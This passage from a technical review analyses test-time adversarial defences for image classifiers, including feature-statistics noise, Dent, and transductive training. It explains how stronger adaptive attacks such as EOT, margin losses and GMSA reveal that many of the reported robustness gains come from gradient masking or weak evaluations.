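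The module's random draws add no information about any image's true class beyond what the features of the whole batch contain. So even an ideal classifier could not predict the class better from the module's output than from the features that went in.

A real classifier isn't ideal, though, and noise can help when an attacker has fooled it. As the table shows, noise sometimes moves an image just beyond the decision boundary back to the right side. However, it also sometimes moves a correctly classified image near the boundary to the wrong side.

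For images far from the boundary, the noise in different channels largely cancels. In the channel with dogs at 1 and cats at 4, when α = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. This equals the distance from either class to the midpoint, so a classifier using this channel alone would mislabel 16% of clean images. With 25 such channels of equal weight, the margin grows 25 times but the noise only five times, so the error rate falls below one in a million. But an attack that swaps dogs and cats in all 25 channels succeeds just as reliably, so this noise gives no protection against a large, coordinated change to the features.

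A more plausible source of real robustness is training with the module on. For two classes, small noise adds approximately

½ · p · (1 − p) · s²

to the average cross-entropy loss, where p is the base model's probability for the true class. Training can reduce this penalty by making predictions more confident or by making s smaller. The second option means relying less on channels that vary a lot between images. This could make the network harder to fool, but it could also do damage, because channels that separate the classes well are bound to vary between images of different classes. Switching off the noise in the trained network, as Addepalli and colleagues did with theirs, would separate this effect from the effect of randomness at prediction time.

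### A batch of one, or of identical images

If a batch contains a single image, μ_b equals μ̄ and σ_b equals σ̄. Both spreads are then zero and the equations reduce to v_b = u_b, so FSU has no effect. The same happens when all the images in the batch are identical, or when they differ but have the same channel means and standard deviations.

Small batches also weaken the noise. If the images are independent draws from a population in which the channel mean has variance V, the expected value of S_μ² is

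V · (B − 1)/B

That is 50% of V for a batch of two, 75% for a batch of four and 99% for a batch of 100. With these equations, a service that classifies uploaded pictures one at a time would run the base model, so a robust accuracy measured in batches of 100 does not apply to it.

An evaluator can also switch the module off by accident, by putting K copies of one image into a single batch to average gradients over K draws of the noise. With FSU, this gives K copies of the base model's output. Repeating the whole original batch K times avoids the problem, because it leaves both spreads unchanged while every copy gets its own noise.

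The code may behave differently from the equations here. An implementation that divides by B − 1 instead of B, as many statistical functions do by default, computes 0/0 for a batch of one. For a batch of identical images, the forward pass works, but the square root has an infinite slope at zero, so backpropagation may return "not a number". Adding a small constant under the root prevents the infinite slope but leaves a small amount of noise.

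### Gradients through the other images

Because S_μ depends on every image in the batch, so does the rebuilt feature of each one. To find out how strongly, differentiate S_μ² with respect to the mean of image j. The batch average μ̄ also moves when μ_j does, but its contribution vanishes because the deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is 2(μ_j − μ̄)/B, and the chain rule gives

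∂S_μ/∂μ_j = (μ_j − μ̄) / (B · S_μ)

The resampled mean of image i therefore has a derivative with respect to the mean of any other image j:

∂μ′_i/∂μ_j = α · ε_i · (μ_j − μ̄) / (B · S_μ)

For image i's own mean, the derivative is 1 plus the same expression with j = i. Similar formulas hold for S_σ.

In the batch with means of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the derivative of S_μ with respect to the fourth mean is 1.5/(4 × 1.118), or 0.34. Raising that mean by 0.1 raises S_μ by about 0.034, which changes the noise on all four images. The derivative is the same in the compressed batch, because the fourth mean's deviation from the batch average and S_μ are both five times smaller.

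With 100 images, the derivative for an image one standard deviation from the average is only 0.01. As with the mean in batch normalisation, these small influences add up when many images move together. In the batch of four, moving every mean 0.1 closer to the average lowers S_μ by about 0.09. The total is similar for a larger batch, because each image has less influence but there are more images to move.

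These terms have a random sign because each contains ε_i. When an attack targets the margin between two fixed classes, and only pooling and the linear layer follow the module, the terms through the other images have an expected value of zero. So does the part of image i's own gradient that runs through S_μ. The expected gradient is then the base model's gradient, which an attacker can compute by switching the module off, without drawing any noise.

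Attacking the base model is therefore more than a transfer test here, because the attack follows the true expected gradient of the defended network's margin as long as it doesn't stop when the base model first makes a mistake. Even with the module on, a single draw gives nearly the right gradient for this objective when the batch is large, since the random part is of order 1/B. FSU in this position barely hides the gradient from an attacker who uses a margin loss.

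Cross-entropy, by contrast, is a convex function of the logits, so adding noise raises its average value. An attack that maximises average cross-entropy over the whole batch can therefore raise its objective by pushing the images' channel means apart, which increases S_μ. The extra noise helps the attacker on images that the base model still classifies correctly, because it causes more mistakes, but it helps the defender on images that are already beyond the decision boundary.

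Suppose the margin m is −1 in a two-class problem. When the spread s of the noise on the margin grows from 0.5 to 2, the average cross-entropy rises from about 1.3 to about 1.6, so the attack has improved by this measure, but the chance of a correct label also rises, from 2% to 31%. An attacker who wants wrong labels should therefore lower the spread once the margin is negative, which can be done by maximising the probability of error, 1 − Φ(m/s), instead of the average loss. The gradient of that objective includes the effect of every image in the batch on s, so code that treats S_μ as a constant during backpropagation would omit the terms needed for this attack.

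## Feature Statistics with Uncertainty: what the reported robustness shows

Wang and colleagues published the first version of their paper in March 2025 and revised it in June. In the first version, FSU greatly improves accuracy under PGD and the CW attack but makes almost no difference under AutoAttack. If FSU made these networks much harder to fool, accuracy under AutoAttack should have improved too.

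### The experiments in the first version

Wang and colleagues tested their networks in batches of 1,000 images, large enough for the noise to reach its full strength. They kept the module on both when computing the attacks and when predicting. This is better than attacking the base model and transferring the images to the defended one, as the first tests of closed-loop control did.

For networks trained without adversarial examples, the paper chooses the module's position using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. It reports results for these networks over ten trials with the random seed 6666. For adversarially trained networks, it uses one fixed position late in the network and runs each CW and AutoAttack test once.

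| Network | Attack | Without FSU | With FSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no adversarial training | PGD, 10 steps | 5.27% | 68.98% |
| MLCAT-WP | CW | 0.5% | 83.7% |
| Fine-tuned network | AutoAttack | 46.82% | 45.41% to 47.10% |

MLCAT-WP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights to limit overfitting. On CIFAR-100, an MLCAT-WP network with FSU had 59.0% accuracy under the CW attack, slightly higher than its 58.8% on clean images. The clean accuracies printed for another CIFAR-100 network, MAIL-TRADES, look like copies of the figures for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so comparing them with that network's accuracy under attack would be unreliable.

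Choosing the module's position with FGSM is risky because a one-step attack depends entirely on the gradient at its starting point. The choice may favour positions where that gradient is misleading over positions where adversarial examples are rarer.

An ablation that enables the module at only some stages has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues ran it only on MNIST with FGSM and show the results only in a figure. The module sits early in the MNIST network, so the results may not apply to a module near the end of a CIFAR-10 network.

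The single trials matter most for the AutoAttack result. Suppose the test set has 10,000 images and 1,000 of them lie so close to the decision boundary that the noise decides their predicted labels like a coin toss. The accuracy would then vary between repeated predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. The best result with FSU is 0.28 points above the network without it, less than two standard deviations. The worst is 1.41 points below, too large a difference for this noise alone to explain, although differences between training runs could contribute.

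Repeated trials would make the scores more precise, but they wouldn't strengthen the attacks the way EOT can. The first version doesn't report averaging over noise draws for any attack.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Wang and colleagues say that FSU helps against untargeted attacks but is weak against targeted ones. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label. AutoAttack uses both kinds, and its targeted attacks try several wrong classes in turn for each image, which could explain why FSU does so much worse against it.

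But targeted attacks are also stronger in general. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes AutoAttack's untargeted versions of APGD as fast but less effective, and says its targeted versions are very effective but take a lot of compute. A defence that only makes adversarial examples a little harder to find would therefore tend to look better against the untargeted versions, so the pattern need not come from anything specific to FSU.

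The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks also can't define a kind of robustness. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can run a targeted attack on every wrong class, which is nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, and use whichever succeeds. Robust accuracy against this attacker therefore can't be higher than accuracy under all the targeted attacks combined. If AutoAttack leaves 47% accuracy, robust accuracy against untargeted attackers is also at most 47%, given the same limit on the size of the change.

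So the explanation is, at most, about which search methods fail against FSU. Knowing that would be useful, but it wouldn't make the CW result evidence of robustness.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also provide a way to test the explanation. Their untargeted version of APGD starts with cross-entropy and is almost as effective as the targeted versions. If this attack reduced FSU's accuracy about as much as AutoAttack does, the strength of the attack, rather than the use of a target, would explain the drop.

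### Why the CW attack could fail on a noisy network

The CW figures have another likely explanation. Wang and colleagues ran the attack with a confidence setting of zero, so it stops pushing an image further once a wrong class scores as high as the true class or slightly higher. A fresh draw of noise can then easily restore the correct label.

Without FSU, accuracy under the CW attack was 0.5%, which suggests that the test did not tightly limit the size of the change. Adversarially trained networks usually keep more than 40% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, so the CW attack was probably making larger changes. With FSU, the CW attack left 83.7% accuracy on the MLCAT-WP network, while AutoAttack left no more than 47.10% on the fine-tuned network. These may be different networks, but an attack that can make larger changes should not do so much worse.

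Noise at the boundary can't account for the whole 83.7%, however. Suppose only average pooling and a linear layer follow the module. The noise on the margin between two classes is then symmetric, so an image that the network mislabels with the noise off gets the correct label in fewer than half of all draws. If a is the accuracy with noise, and q is the share of the attacked images that the network classifies correctly with the noise off, then

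a ≤ q + ½ · (1 − q), so q ≥ 2a − 1

For a = 83.7%, q is at least 67.4%, so the noise-free network would classify at least two thirds of these "adversarial" images correctly. The attack never pushed those images over the decision boundary. For the CIFAR-100 result, q is at least 18%. These bounds ignore the small sampling error from a single trial.

The CW attack could make this mistake because it usually keeps the smallest change that has produced a wrong label at any step, even if the label came from a single unlucky noise draw. If the true class leads by two standard deviations of the noise, the network gives a wrong label in 2.3% of draws, but the chance of at least one wrong label in 100 steps is 90%. On a fresh draw, the network still returns the correct label 98% of the time.

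The attacker can reduce this effect by averaging the margin over K draws before deciding whether an image counts as a success. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of s/√K, where s is the standard deviation for one draw. For an image that has the same 90% chance of a false success over 100 steps, the chance of a correct label on a fresh draw is then

Φ( 2/√K )

| Draws averaged at each step (K) | True class's average lead, in units of s | Chance of the correct label on one fresh draw |
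|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 56% |

The calculation assumes two competing classes and an image whose margin stays about the same. Under these assumptions, the last column does not depend on s, so even weak noise can make the CW attack appear to fail if the attack's steps are small enough for it to stop within the noise.

This explanation fits the CIFAR-100 result particularly well. If the attack returns images that the network still classifies correctly on nearly every draw, accuracy under attack should be close to clean accuracy. The excess of 0.2 points could easily be chance. A competent attacker would never accept an expected accuracy above the clean one, because they can always submit the clean image.

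It also explains why AutoAttack is less affected. Of its four attacks, only FAB looks for the smallest change, and an image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

That rule can make a random defence look weaker than it is. If the network mislabels an image on 10% of draws, and each of the four attacks returns it essentially unchanged, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four checks gives a wrong label. This could explain some of the 1.41-point loss in the worst AutoAttack result. So the AutoAttack results don't show that FSU makes a network less robust, though they show that the 83-point gain under the CW attack doesn't carry over to a test with a fixed bound.

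### The PGD result needs another explanation

The small-change explanation doesn't account for the jump from 5.27% without FSU to 68.98% with it, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the first wrong label, and a network trained without adversarial examples usually offers little resistance. Chen and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-20 had 0% accuracy under PGD at only 2/255. The 5.27% is a little high by comparison, so the ten-step attack may have been weak even before FSU made the network harder to attack.

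If only pooling and a linear layer follow the module here too, the bound on q applies, and the noise-free network must classify at least 38% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 5.27% for the network without FSU. Randomness at prediction time therefore can't explain the whole gain. Either training with the module made the network harder to fool, or the attack became worse at finding adversarial examples.

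Training may have made the network truly robust, but 68.98% accuracy under ten-step PGD would be remarkably high for a network that never trained on attacked images, even though that attack is a much weaker test than AutoAttack.

The loss function is a more ordinary possible explanation. Training with noise can make a network more confident, and extreme confidence can make the cross-entropy gradient unusable, as it did in the ballot classifiers. Averaging over noise would not help if the gradient rounds to zero in every draw.

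A margin loss would avoid this problem. An evaluator could run PGD twice on the same trained network, once with cross-entropy and once with a margin between logits, using at least 100 steps each time. If accuracy were near 69% with cross-entropy and near zero with the margin loss, the choice of loss would explain the result. If accuracy stayed high with both, training would be a more plausible explanation, and a much more thorough attack would be worth running.

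Noise that the attack does not average out may still contribute to the reported robustness if the module comes early in the network, because later layers can turn a small random change in the features into a large change in the gradient.

### The June revision

The revised version, from June, claims gains of up to 17.13% under AutoAttack and 34.82% under the CW attack. If these are percentage points, the CW figure is less than half the 83.2 points that the MLCAT-WP network gained in the first version, from March. The AutoAttack figure would be about 60 times the fine-tuned network's largest gain in that version, 0.28 points.

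Such differences are hard to explain by chance. Wang and colleagues may have changed the attack settings, the networks, the training or how they select results, and each change would alter what the gains mean. Even if the percentages are relative, an increase of 17.13% on a base of 46.82% would be about eight points, far more than the March results showed.

A large AutoAttack gain would be the strongest evidence for FSU so far, but only if the attack used the module and averaged over its noise. Transferring AutoAttack's default output from the base model could produce the same gain. Suppose the base model has 85% accuracy on clean images and 47% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack then changes 38% of the images, many of which may lie just past the decision boundary. If the noise restores the correct label for almost half of them, accuracy rises by nearly 19 points, but an attack that continued past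 the boundary would remove most of this gain.

This calculation shows that we can't tell from the size of the gain whether the revision made that mistake unless we also know the number of draws, the state of the module during the attack and the rule for choosing the final images. The same applies to the 34.82% gain under the CW attack, which also depends on the confidence setting and on any limit on the size of the change.

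### Tests that could settle the question

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on FSU, so it would be wrong to call the defence broken. RobustBench, the usual public ranking of defended classifiers by robust accuracy, is unlikely to provide such an attack. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it accepts models with randomness in the forward pass only if they have concrete provable guarantees, which FSU does not. Its maintainers explain that random defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without substantially improving robustness.

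The easiest test is to classify the adversarial images from the original experiments again with the noise off. If the explanation of the CW result is right, the MLCAT-WP network should classify at least about two thirds of its adversarial images correctly. In that case, the attack failed to find adversarial examples for the network's average output, and the 83.7% would be weak evidence about whether such examples exist.

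A better attack would compute the adversarial images with the noise off and score them with the noise on. For a module just before the final pooling, the gradient of the margin with the noise off equals its expected gradient with the noise on. The evaluator should use a margin loss, continue after the first wrong label and keep the image with the worst final margin. Scoring each image on many fresh noise draws would then give its average accuracy. If accuracy fell close to that of the same trained network with the noise off throughout, the noise would add little protection.

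If the module comes earlier in the network, the attacker should keep it on and use EOT, raising K from 1 to 10, 20 and 200 until accuracy stops falling. Reporting PGD and the CW attack separately would help. With the module near the end, PGD with a margin loss should barely change as K grows, while the CW attack with zero confidence should improve considerably. If PGD also improved a lot, gradient noise would matter more than the equations suggest.

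Even perfect averaging would leave the CW attack near the boundary, where a fresh draw still gives the correct label almost half the time. To get past this, the attacker can require the wrong class to lead by a confidence margin κ. With the noise off during the attack and two competing classes, the chance of a correct label on a fresh draw is at most

Φ( −κ/s )

That is 16% when κ equals s, 2.3% at twice s and 0.1% at three times s. The evaluator can estimate s by classifying the same image in the same batch 100 times and measuring how much the margin varies. A single value of κ may not suit every image, because s depends on which classes compete.

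A larger κ requires a larger change to the image, and that extra distance should count in FSU's favour. If the margin falls by 4 for each unit of ℓ2 length near the boundary, and s is 0.5, reaching κ = 1 requires an additional 0.25 units. A plot of accuracy against the size of the change would show how much distance the noise adds. The raw success rate of an attack with no size limit can't show this, since such an attack can eventually fool almost any network.

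The targeted explanation needs a separate comparison, which an evaluator could make by running a targeted CW attack with κ = 0 and an untargeted one with a large κ. The targeted attack should do much better if FSU is weak against targeted attacks as such, while the untargeted one should do much better if the CW attack fails because it stops too close to the decision boundary.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat the tests with batches of 1, 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 images. The noise should have about 90% of its full variance in a batch of ten, so most of any benefit from noise at prediction time should appear as the batch grows from one image to ten. Any benefit present with one image must come from training.

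Testing with a single image is especially useful because, if the code follows the published equations, the network is then deterministic and the standard version of AutoAttack applies without EOT. Running this test on the CIFAR-10 network that scored 68.98% would show how much of that score remains under a standard attack when the noise has no effect.

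## Dent: a defence that updates normalisation on the test batch

Dent, short for "defensive entropy minimization", changes some of a network's weights to suit each batch, whereas FSU keeps the weights fixed and lets the other images in the batch affect only the size of the noise. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), a different group from FSU's designers, developed Dent in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* from methods that help classifiers cope with corrupted images. It can be added to an existing network without retraining. Under AutoAttack it seemed to raise the robust accuracy of strong CIFAR-10 models by more than 20 points, but nearly all of this gain disappeared in a later evaluation.

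### How Dent adapts

After a batch normalisation layer has rescaled a channel, it multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. These numbers are a small part of the network's weights, and Dent changes only them. It uses the entropy of the predicted class probabilities as its objective:

H = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c

Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. Entropy doesn't depend on the true label, so the defence can compute it at prediction time. For each batch, Dent works as follows.

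1. Start from the trained values of γ and β.
2. Run the batch through the network, normalising either with running statistics or with batch statistics.
3. Compute the entropy of the predictions and its gradient with respect to γ and β.
4. Take one step that lowers the entropy and return to step 2, usually for 10 to 30 rounds.
5. Classify the batch with the adapted network, then reset γ and β before the next batch.

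A variant called Dent+ gives every image its own γ and β and needs only six rounds. For networks without adversarial training, Dent can also blur the input, and it adjusts the amount of blur in the same way.

Wang and colleagues tested Dent with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Dent raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues from 59.5% to 74.7%, and Dent+ raised it to 82.3%, not far below the network's 89.6% on clean images. A network by Ding and colleagues rose from 41.4% to 47.6% with Dent and 64.4% with Dent+. At ε = 1.5/255, ten rounds of Dent with blurring raised a normally trained network from 8.8% to 45.4%. Ten rounds take about 26 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

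### Entropy and wrong labels

It isn't obvious why making a network more confident should correct its mistakes. Take two classes, let m be the logit margin of the true class, and let p be its probability. The derivative of the entropy is

dH/dm = −m · p · (1 − p)

A small gradient step that lowers the prediction entropy for one image therefore moves m further from zero, whether m is positive or negative. This raises the network's confidence in the label it already predicts, even if that label is wrong.

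The other images can change this, because plain Dent shares γ and β across the batch. At m = −0.1, the derivative's magnitude is only 0.025, so the image has little influence on the update, and the rest of the batch may move it back to the correct side. At m = −1, the magnitude is 0.20, eight times as large. Dent should therefore do much better on images just beyond the decision boundary than on images that the network confidently mislabels.

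Attacks can easily produce confident errors. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, compared entropy with error rates on three datasets. For clean images, low entropy came with few errors, which is why minimising it can help with natural corruption. For PGD images, the error rate was high even at very low entropy, and stronger attacks generally produced lower entropy. Their defence therefore alters the image to raise its entropy before lowering it. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) likewise found plain entropy minimisation very sensitive to maliciously altered inputs.

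### Batch size

Wang and colleagues varied the batch size on an adversarially trained network. The results in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* depend heavily on where the means and variances come from:

| Images per batch | Running statistics, clean | Running statistics, attacked | Batch statistics, clean | Batch statistics, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 70.4% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
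| 2 | 86.0% | 69.5% | 68.1% | 35.9% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 53.0% |
| 16 | 86.1% | 61.9% | 83.4% | 55.3% |
| 128 | 86.4% | 52.0% | 86.1% | 51.4% |
| 256 | 86.6% | 49.3% | 86.5% | 49.8% |

With batch statistics, accuracy falls quickly when the batch has fewer than about ten images, and with a single image it is close to the 10% expected from guessing. In a batch of one, the layer subtracts each channel's mean over the positions of that image. The channel's output then always has a mean of β, so later layers receive no information about how strongly the channel was active overall. Larger batches bring the estimates closer to the values the network was trained with. If a channel's mean varies between images with standard deviation s, the average over eight images has an error of about 0.35s, and the average over 128 an error of 0.09s. FSU is less affected by small batches, since with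 a batch of one it returns its base model's prediction.

With running statistics, clean accuracy stays within a percentage point at every batch size, but accuracy under attack falls by 21 points as the batch grows from one image to 256. One possible reason is that more images share a single change to γ and β, so it helps each of them less. Another is that an update fitted to one image is harder for the attacker to anticipate, in which case the 70.4% at batch size one is partly due to a weak attack.

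Mixed batches gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on attacked images after ten rounds with running statistics was 62.4% when the batch had one attacked image and 15 clean ones, and 47.6% when attacked images made up 90% of the batch. They suggest that clean images already have low entropy, so the attacked image determines the update almost alone. The derivative supports this, since its size is only about 0.0005 at a margin of 10. A single attacked image among confident clean ones would then affect the update much as it does in a batch of one.

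### When new statistics help

Replacing the running statistics with batch statistics, without changing γ and β, raised a normally trained network's accuracy from 8.8% to 11.7% at ε = 1.5/255. The same change lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8% at ε = 8/255, and by three points under the ℓ2 norm.

Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A normally trained network's running statistics come from clean images. An attack shifts the features so that those statistics no longer fit, and new estimates from the attacked batch partly correct the mismatch. An adversarially trained network trains on attacked images, so its running statistics may already fit them well. New estimates from one batch then add sampling error and correct very little.

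The pattern is less regular when Dent also updates γ and β. For the adversarially trained network, adding batch statistics then lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 57.3% to 53.0% but raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 49.9% to 50.4%. For the normally trained network, it raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 16.8% to 21.2% but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by a percentage point.

### Who moves last

Wang and colleagues' main argument for Dent is that the defender moves last. Dent adapts after every change to the image, so the attacker always follows a "stale" gradient, computed on the previous version of the network. They argue that this is not gradient masking of the kinds Athalye and colleagues described, because the update is deterministic, has no broken derivatives and helps even after one step.

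However, a white-box attacker can avoid the stale gradient. Because Dent resets γ and β between batches and draws no random numbers, anyone with a copy can compute the adapted network for a batch before submitting it. The paper's code sketch may also have hidden part of the gradient. It updates the parameters with an ordinary PyTorch optimiser, and PyTorch does not backpropagate through such a step, so an attack on that code treats the adapted γ and β as constants even though they depend on the image.

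Wang and colleagues tried to attack Dent's updates by running AutoAttack on the unadapted network, so that Dent could not respond until the images were finished. For a normally trained network, accuracy on these images was 11.6% without Dent and 82.5% with it. Wang and colleagues saw this as a sign that Dent benefits from moving last. But AutoAttack applied directly to Dent reduced accuracy to 21.2%, so most of the images had adversarial examples against Dent, and the transferred ones were weak. AutoAttack's images are often only barely misclassified, and Dent corrects such images most easily.

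Their check on the number of attack steps is only partly reassuring. Accuracy under the cross-entropy version of APGD barely changed between 100 steps (49.4%) and 800 (49.0%), but extra steps can't supply terms missing from the gradient. A version of AutoAttack with a larger computing budget also lowered the normally trained network's accuracy from 45.4% to 38.3%.

### The game between attacker and defender

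Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, turned the order of moves into an explicit threat model. (They are a different group from the designers of closed-loop control.) Transductive learning means learning from the same unlabelled inputs that the model must label. One round of their game goes like this:

1. The defender trains a base model F₀ on labelled training data.
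2. The attacker receives a clean test batch U with its labels, and changes every image within the allowed bound to produce U′.
3. The defender receives U′ without labels, runs the adaptation procedure Γ and obtains a new model, Γ(U′).
4. A referee measures the accuracy of Γ(U′) on U′.

The attacker knows the base model, the training data and the whole of Γ, except for its private randomness, meaning any random numbers that Γ draws after the attacker's move. The attacker's problem is

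max over U′ of L( Γ(U′), U′ )

Here U′ appears twice because changing an image changes both the input and the network that processes it. Finding Γ(U′) is itself an optimisation problem, so the attacker faces a nested optimisation problem.

An attack on the unadapted model maximises L(F₀, U′) instead, so it finds images that fool F₀ rather than the adapted model that will classify them. If adaptation changes the model substantially, the attack may fail even though another U′ within the same bound would have succeeded.

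The obvious improvement is to repeat the process by attacking the current model, letting the defence adapt to the result, attacking the adapted model, and so on. Chen and colleagues call this the Fixed Point Attack and found it weak against some defences. Suppose a defence turns into model B when it receives images that fool model A, and back into A when it receives images that fool B. The attacker will keep producing images for the wrong model, even if some images would fool both.

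### Greedy Model Space Attack

Chen and colleagues' solution, the Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA), keeps every model that the defence has produced and attacks them all together:

1. Attack the base model F₀ with PGD to get a first batch U₀.
2. Run the defence on U₀ to get the model F₁.
3. Start again from the clean images and find a batch U₁ that fools both F₀ and F₁.
4. Run the defence on U₁ to get F₂, then attack F₀, F₁ and F₂ together, and continue for a set number of rounds.
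5. For each batch produced, measure how badly the model adapted to that batch does on it, and submit the worst case for the defender.

GMSA-AVG maximises the average loss over the stored models. GMSA-MIN maximises the smallest of their losses, so it concentrates on the model that is hardest to fool. Both rely on transfer, since images that fool many versions of the defence will probably fool the next one too. GMSA resembles EOT, but it averages over adapted models instead of noise draws and never needs a gradient through Γ.

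For Dent, Chen and colleagues used Dent+ with batches of 128 and tested 1,000 images. They wanted confident errors, so for each image they ran PGD 14 times with margin losses, five times untargeted and once for each of the nine wrong classes. They kept the version that gave a wrong class the highest probability. The table shows three of the seven networks they tested, including one by Wong and colleagues:

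| Network | Without Dent, AutoAttack | Dent+, AutoAttack applied directly | Dent+, AutoAttack transferred | Dent+, confident PGD transferred | Dent+, lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Wong and colleagues | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Ding and colleagues | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.9% | 39.1% |

Direct AutoAttack should have been the strongest of these attacks because it used the most information about the defence, but it was by far the weakest. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, whichever mechanism causes it. For each of the seven networks, the lowest result for Dent+ was between 0.6 points below and 2.4 points above the base model's result. Even a gain of one or two points may not be real, since the base models were tested with AutoAttack and Dent+ with other attacks.

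Here, confident PGD on the unadapted network did almost as well as GMSA, so the earlier attacks had failed mainly because they stopped too close to the decision boundary. This also supports the less flattering explanation of Dent's high accuracy in small batches, because Dent+ also fits its update to individual images. However, Chen and colleagues did not re-test Dent with one image per batch.

An attacker who chose which images arrived together did more damage. Chen and colleagues collected up to 256 attacked images, sorted them by label and sent them to Dent+ in that order. Accuracy fell to between 2.5 and 7.7 points below that of the base models. This is probably because the Dent+ objective rewards predictions that cover all the classes evenly across the batch, as well as low entropy for each image. A sorted batch of 128 might contain only five of the ten classes, and the correct labels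 would then score worse on this objective than labels spread evenly over all ten.

### Defences that GMSA broke

The full attack mattered much more for a defence that Chen and colleagues built themselves from a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). The defence trains a new network from scratch on the labelled training images and the unlabelled attacked batch, and encourages features that don't reveal which of the two sets an image came from. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 66.61% under transferred AutoAttack, 60.54% under transferred PGD and 53.98% under the Fixed Point Attack. GMSA-AVG reduced accuracy to 5.53%. The first three attacks alone would have made DANN look clearly better than ordinary adversarial training, which kept 39.49% under AutoAttack.

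Runtime masking and cleansing, a 2020 defence by Wu and colleagues, adapts the network to one image at a time. It briefly trains the network on the 1,024 clean and adversarial training examples whose features are closest to those of the image, then carries the adapted weights over to the next image. With an adversarially trained base model, it had 77.9% accuracy under transferred AutoAttack but 39.6% under GMSA-MIN, less than the base model's 44.3%. The test was easier for the defender because the attacker did not see the weights carried over from earlier images.

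### Retraining with private randomness

One defence, transductive adversarial training, partly withstood GMSA. The defender waits for the attacked batch, then adversarially trains a new network from scratch, with new random starting weights and random choices during training. The attacker can train similar networks but can't know the weights of this one. Chen and colleagues built their attack on ten such networks and tested the attacked images on another. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 54.12% under the strongest attack, GMSA-AVG, compared with 45.29% for a fixed adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. An earlier version, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), reported a similar gain, from 41.06% to 53.53%, for a method that also matched the features of training and test images.

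The gain seems to come from keeping the weights secret until the attacker has produced the images, rather than from the network learning something useful from them. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tested whether learning from the test batch helped by training with and without it, using fresh randomness each time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under GMSA was 51.6% in both cases. On MNIST, using the test batch lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 90.0%.

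Secret weights can give real protection in this game, just as noise can when no single change to an image works for every draw. But the 54.12% depends on how well the attack transfers from ten networks to an eleventh, and a larger collection of networks might lower it. It also applies only while the weights stay secret. If an attacker obtained them and ran an ordinary white-box attack, the new network would probably be about as vulnerable as any other trained the same way.

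This takes an enormous amount of computation. Chen and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network for 110 epochs, or 5.5 million passes over individual training images, and many of those images first needed a ten-step attack. Divided across a batch of 128 test images, that is about 43,000 training passes per image classified. If the test images contribute nothing, the defender could train the networks in advance, but would still need a new one for each round of the game.

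Palumbo and colleagues also let the defender refuse to classify an image that lies close to the decision boundary. Using a version of GMSA designed for this option, they measured 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This figure is not comparable with 54.12%, because refusing an attacked image counts as a success. Accuracy without the test batch was 72.5%, so the batch again added little.

### Evaluations since then

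Nobody appears to have published a stronger attack on Dent. Croce and colleagues left it out of their nine re-tests and referred readers to Chen and colleagues' analysis. Researchers still test related defences mainly on images made to attack an unadapted or substitute model. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) aims to protect Tent, the entropy-minimising method Dent builds on, from attacked images. It tests only transfer attacks and leaves adaptive ones to future work. But *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) shows that an attacker can follow gradients from one image to another through the batch statistics they share.

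The same practice is common for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) runs PGD on undefended CLIP and then tests several defences on the resulting images, assuming that attackers know the public model but not what its operator has added. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's image features at prediction time, also reports some robustness against adaptive attacks.

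## Who controls the other images in the batch

When a prediction depends on the whole batch, a robustness claim is incomplete without an account of where the other images come from. They might be clean images from unrelated users, images the attacker has altered, or a fixed set that the operator keeps secret. Published evaluations often omit this information, though the choice can change both the measured accuracy and which kinds of attack are possible.

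### Comparison images that the attacker has altered

*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that tries to undo an attack by changing the image a second time. The defence has no access to the true label, so it uses a contrastive loss, which needs no labels. This loss is low when the network gives similar features to altered copies of one image, such as crops and recoloured versions, and different features to copies of other images. Mao and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier also raise the contrastive loss, although the attacker isn't trying to change it.

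1. Add a little random noise to the incoming image.
2. Make altered copies of the image and of a set of comparison images.
3. Compute the contrastive loss and its gradient with respect to the incoming image's pixels.
4. Take a small step that lowers the loss, keep the total change within a fixed bound, and return to step 2, for 40 rounds.
5. Classify the result with the unchanged base model.

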